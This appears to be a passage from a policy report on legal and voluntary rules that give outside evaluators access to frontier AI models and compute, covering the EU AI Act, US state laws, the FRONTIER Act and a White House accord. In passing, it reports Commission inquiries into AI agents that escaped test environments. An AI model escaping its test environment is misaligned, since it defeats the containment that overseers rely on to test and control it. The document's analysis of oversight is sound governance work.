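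The threat of a fine makes developers share only the compute and model access that the law requires. European rules cover both, whereas American laws have so far mostly required developers to publish documents and report incidents.

### What the EU's Code of Practice promises evaluators

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in November that these duties include using outside experts to test the models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act.

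Under the Code's safety chapter, which appears in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories give outside evaluators:

- **Access** suited to the test, which may include word probabilities, activations, gradients, the raw chain of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.
- **Information** such as the model's standing instructions, relevant training data and earlier test results.
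- **Time** to prepare, run and analyse the tests. The Code gives 20 working days as an appropriate minimum for most risks, while METR had about 15 with GPT-5.
- **Resources**, including a compute budget for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and engineering help to fix bugs or refusals that would lower the model's scores.

The Code requires an "adequate" compute budget but gives no figure. It also requires tests to draw out at least as much of a model's ability as a relevant attacker could, which implies a token allowance at least as large as the attacker could afford. Signatories promise not to store or analyse evaluators' questions and the model's answers without permission, which protects evaluators' secrets.

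Evaluators must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer, according to the Code's glossary (European Commission (2025)). Using the developer's compute is presumably compatible with this, since the Code requires developers to supply it. An evaluator with a right to compute is more independent than one that relies on free credits, because the developer cannot lawfully withdraw the compute after a harsh report.

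A developer may skip outside evaluation if the new model is no riskier than one already assessed or one on sale before the Code appeared. The new model's test scores must be no higher than the older one's, so a record-setting model cannot qualify. A developer may also skip outside evaluation if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found no qualified evaluator. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the model's risks. The search exception could become a loophole if very few organisations count as qualified.

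The Code requires a full assessment at least before a model goes on the market, and only lighter tests earlier, so a model that a developer keeps for its own staff may never get one. The developer writes the public summary of the results and may remove sensitive commercial information from it.

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Developers that do not sign must meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

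### The Commission's own power to demand access

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, may also test models itself, either to investigate a systemic risk or when a developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance. It may appoint independent experts to do the testing, and it may fine a developer that fails to provide access.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what the Commission may demand, including source code, weights, the machines that host the model and every level of access the developer's employees have. This goes well beyond what Anthropic gives METR, which cannot see details of model architecture. The Commission may also order the developer to switch off any logging of the tests.

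The regulation lets the Commission set a minimum speed and throughput (how much text the model must process in a given time), though it does not use the word "compute". A throughput requirement obliges the developer to reserve computing capacity. The Commission could set higher limits in its decision, whereas METR had to ask OpenAI for them during the Hugging Face investigation. The regulation's article on access does not mention payment.

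The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues". Later that month, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which included questions about outside evaluations. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives it as 24 August.

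On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. Virkkunen told reporters the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. By early December it was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information, so it had not yet used its power to demand access from either company.

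It is hard to tell whether the European rules have already made developers more willing to share access with outside auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted embedded evaluators within four months after fines became possible, but the Hugging Face attack in July and Amodei's pledge in September explain the timing at least as well.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework (a plan for managing the worst risks) and to report serious incidents within 15 days. They must also disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they can lawfully report that they used none. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar publication rules and a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither law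 requires an independent audit. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, advocates had wanted both laws to require one.

In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires large developers to have an independent auditor check their compliance with the law every year from 2028. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. An auditor can check much of this compliance from records and test results. Whether it could also demand access to the model and the tokens to run it depends on how broadly a court reads "reasonably necessary".

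### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require more. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July with co-sponsors from both parties, and the House sent it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

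The bill's requirements depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Who checks | An outside auditor with no financial interest in the developer | Also an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department |
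| What they check | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, including for models used only inside the company |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |

OpenAI's revenue and research spending in 2025 alone would make it a very large developer.

Both kinds of checker would have a right to the materials, records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for their work. The bill doesn't list compute, so an assessor who wanted to run a billion-token test would have to argue that access to a system includes enough capacity to test it. A developer could restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. A licensed assessor would have to describe any important limits on its access in its report.

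A very large developer that denied its assessor access could be fined up to $1 million for each day it refused, because each day would count as a separate violation. If the developer in the example were certain to be fined the maximum every day, after three days refusing would cost more than lending.

### The White House accord and early government access

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or founders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies should set up internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee that receives the auditor's reports. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top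 tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither names a common auditor nor sets a testing method, so a developer could satisfy it with an auditor who only reads documents. OpenAI presented its November agreements with four assessors as part of its work under the accord, so the accord may have encouraged developers to share compute and model access. But it cannot settle a dispute over how much they should share.

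Another arrangement gives access to the government instead of independent auditors. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which US officials could examine the best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, an analysis on the legal site Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. A developer that could lose a launch this way has a strong reason to give officials access, even under a framework described as voluntary.

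| Rule | Must the developer give access? | Must it supply compute? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, to outside evaluators | Yes, an "adequate" budget | Voluntary way to meet a legal duty |
| EU Commission's evaluations | Yes, to the Commission and its experts | In effect, through minimum throughput | In force, no demand for access announced |
| California SB 53 | No, only publish and report | No | In force |
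| New York RAISE Act | No, only publish and report | No | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, to materials an auditor needs | Only if an audit needs it | Audits start in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, to materials, staff and systems | Not listed | Bill |
| White House accord | Not specified | Not specified | Voluntary |
| June 2026 framework | To the government, before release | Terms not public | Voluntary in name |

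### Paying auditors from a common fund

The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both forbid developers from making an auditor's pay depend on its findings. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which can influence the auditor's judgement. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. The rule protects this year's fee, but the auditor could lose the future contract, worth $10 million, if it writes a harsh report.

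Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare developers choosing and paying their own assessors with the case of the American energy company Enron. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from Enron in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. They propose that developers pay 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a shared fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund, not the companies, would choose and pay the assessors.

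A company that invests $19 billion to $100 billion a year would contribute about $10 million to $50 million. If OpenAI had paid 0.05 per cent of its total spending in 2025, it would have contributed $17 million, enough to cover the compute and staff time for 42 loans like the one in the example.

The fund would remove the auditor's fear of losing a client, but companies could still refuse access to the assessors it sent. A company could also stop contributing after a bad report unless a law or contract required it to continue. Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to rotate between companies after a set period, so that they do not grow too close to any one company. But each new assessor has to learn the company's systems. In the example of regular assessments, the developer's staff would have to spend another 150 hours setting up access each time the assessor changed.

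Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

As a safeguard when appointing experts, the European Commission must consider any contracts they have had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have agreements with developers, which would count against them but wouldn't automatically exclude them. The evaluators with the most experience of secret models are the most likely to have such ties.

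### Industry bodies and donors

Industries have sometimes organised their own inspections. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the organisations that now inspect German cars and machinery. As the boilers' insurer, the association stood to lose money if its inspectors missed a fault.

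AI developers already have a trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Koivula and Tlaie suggest could start the assessment fund. The companies that signed the White House accord have also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Neither group insures its members against the harm their models cause, so neither loses money if an audit is lax. Insurers could provide an incentive for strict audits, but AI failures may affect many customers at once, which makes them hard to insure.

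Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" to oversee private auditing firms. It could withdraw a firm's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to supervise company auditors.

Donors can pay auditors without any involvement from developers. The roughly $71 million recently committed to METR would buy, at list price, the tokens for about 177 investigations as large as the one into the Hugging Face attack. Koivula and Tlaie considered philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. That may still be true for new evaluators, but money no longer seems to be METR's main constraint. Its broad survey of misalignment at OpenAI needed OpenAI's consent, which donors cannot provide.

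### Public compute

Governments also pay for computers that researchers can use. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, England, has 5,448 AI chips, so it could supply the 50,000 chip-hours in the example audit in just over nine hours. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute.

Public computing resources cannot replace access to a closed model because they do not include its weights. An auditor's queries to Claude or GPT run on machines the developer controls, and outside computing power does not let the auditor see the model's activations or fine-tune it.

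Auditors can still use public compute for other parts of their work. They can study open models, whose weights anyone can download, and train models with planted faults to practise on. They can also use an open model to read transcripts, if the developer lets the transcripts leave its premises. This would reduce one of the problems in the Hugging Face investigation, where the team relied on a model from the company it was investigating.

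A developer could in principle copy its weights to a public machine, but the copy would give a thief another place to steal them from. In the example, if the copy doubled the chance of a leak to 0.2 per cent, it would add $500,000 to the expected cost and save only $300,000 of compute.

### The burden of required audits

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the "aggressive auditing regime" in a draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. The direct cost of audits is small for the largest developers. Three required audits of the size in the example would cost $1.2 million a year in compute and staff time. At its 2025 rate of spending, OpenAI spent that much in less than 20 minutes.

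The burden could be much heavier for smaller companies. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the White House accord describes what its signatories already do, and that turning it into law would impose the full cost on competitors without safety teams. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by exempting from annual audits companies that have spent less than $1 billion on AI in three years. The EU AI Act's threshold is less selective, presuming systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The people who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had written it for 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

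A shortage of auditors may be a bigger problem than the cost. If dozens of companies needed an audit every year, already busy evaluators such as METR could not do them all, and weaker firms would enter the market. The Illinois delay until 2028 gives the field time to train people. The FRONTIER Act's six-monthly assessments would not start until a year after the first licensed assessor could take on a client. The EU also needs more staff, and the drafters of its safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

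### Secrecy in official hands

Requiring developers to share information with governments doesn't mean the public will learn more. By early November, the Trump administration was still refusing to release information about its June framework. The FRONTIER Act would let officials read unredacted assessments but exempt those documents from freedom-of-information requests. In Illinois, by contrast, developers only have to keep a copy of the unredacted audit report, and according to DLA Piper (2026), no state body has an explicit right to see it.

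Secrecy lowers the risk of embarrassing headlines, but it means that the developer gains little public trust from a good result. Officials can also act on what they find. After the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models, a developer has reason to fear that a bad result will prevent a launch.

As a compromise on redactions, the FRONTIER Act lets federal or participating state officials have the Commerce Department review a developer's decision within 30 days if they think it removed too much from a public assessment. A rule like this could have given METR somewhere to appeal when Anthropic redacted most of its key evidence in November, though the reviewer might have agreed with Anthropic.

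### Minimal compliance

Companies may do only as much as a rule demands. Under the Illinois law, auditors check a developer's compliance partly by comparing its conduct with a framework the developer wrote itself. A developer that promises to "test for hacking skills before major launches" can pass more easily than one that promises 1,000 runs of 100 million tokens each. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem for very large developers by having assessors judge whether the framework is good enough, but the assessors would need more access and expertise.

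Brundage and colleagues also fear that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise". Their four AI Assurance Levels let an auditor state how much confidence an audit justifies. They recommend Level 1 as the baseline for advanced AI. It matches the best current practice, in which the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. They recommend Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, the auditor examines the whole company, sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements. At Level 4, the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company.

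Neither the American laws nor the White House accord specifies such a level. The FRONTIER Act's assessments would come closest to Level 2, because they cover internal models, governance and staff. Companies could meet the accord with less than a Level 1 audit. Governments could specify a level in law, or refuse to buy AI from companies whose audits fell short of it, which would reward good audits without a fine. But Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so auditors could not currently comply with a law that required them to rule out deception.
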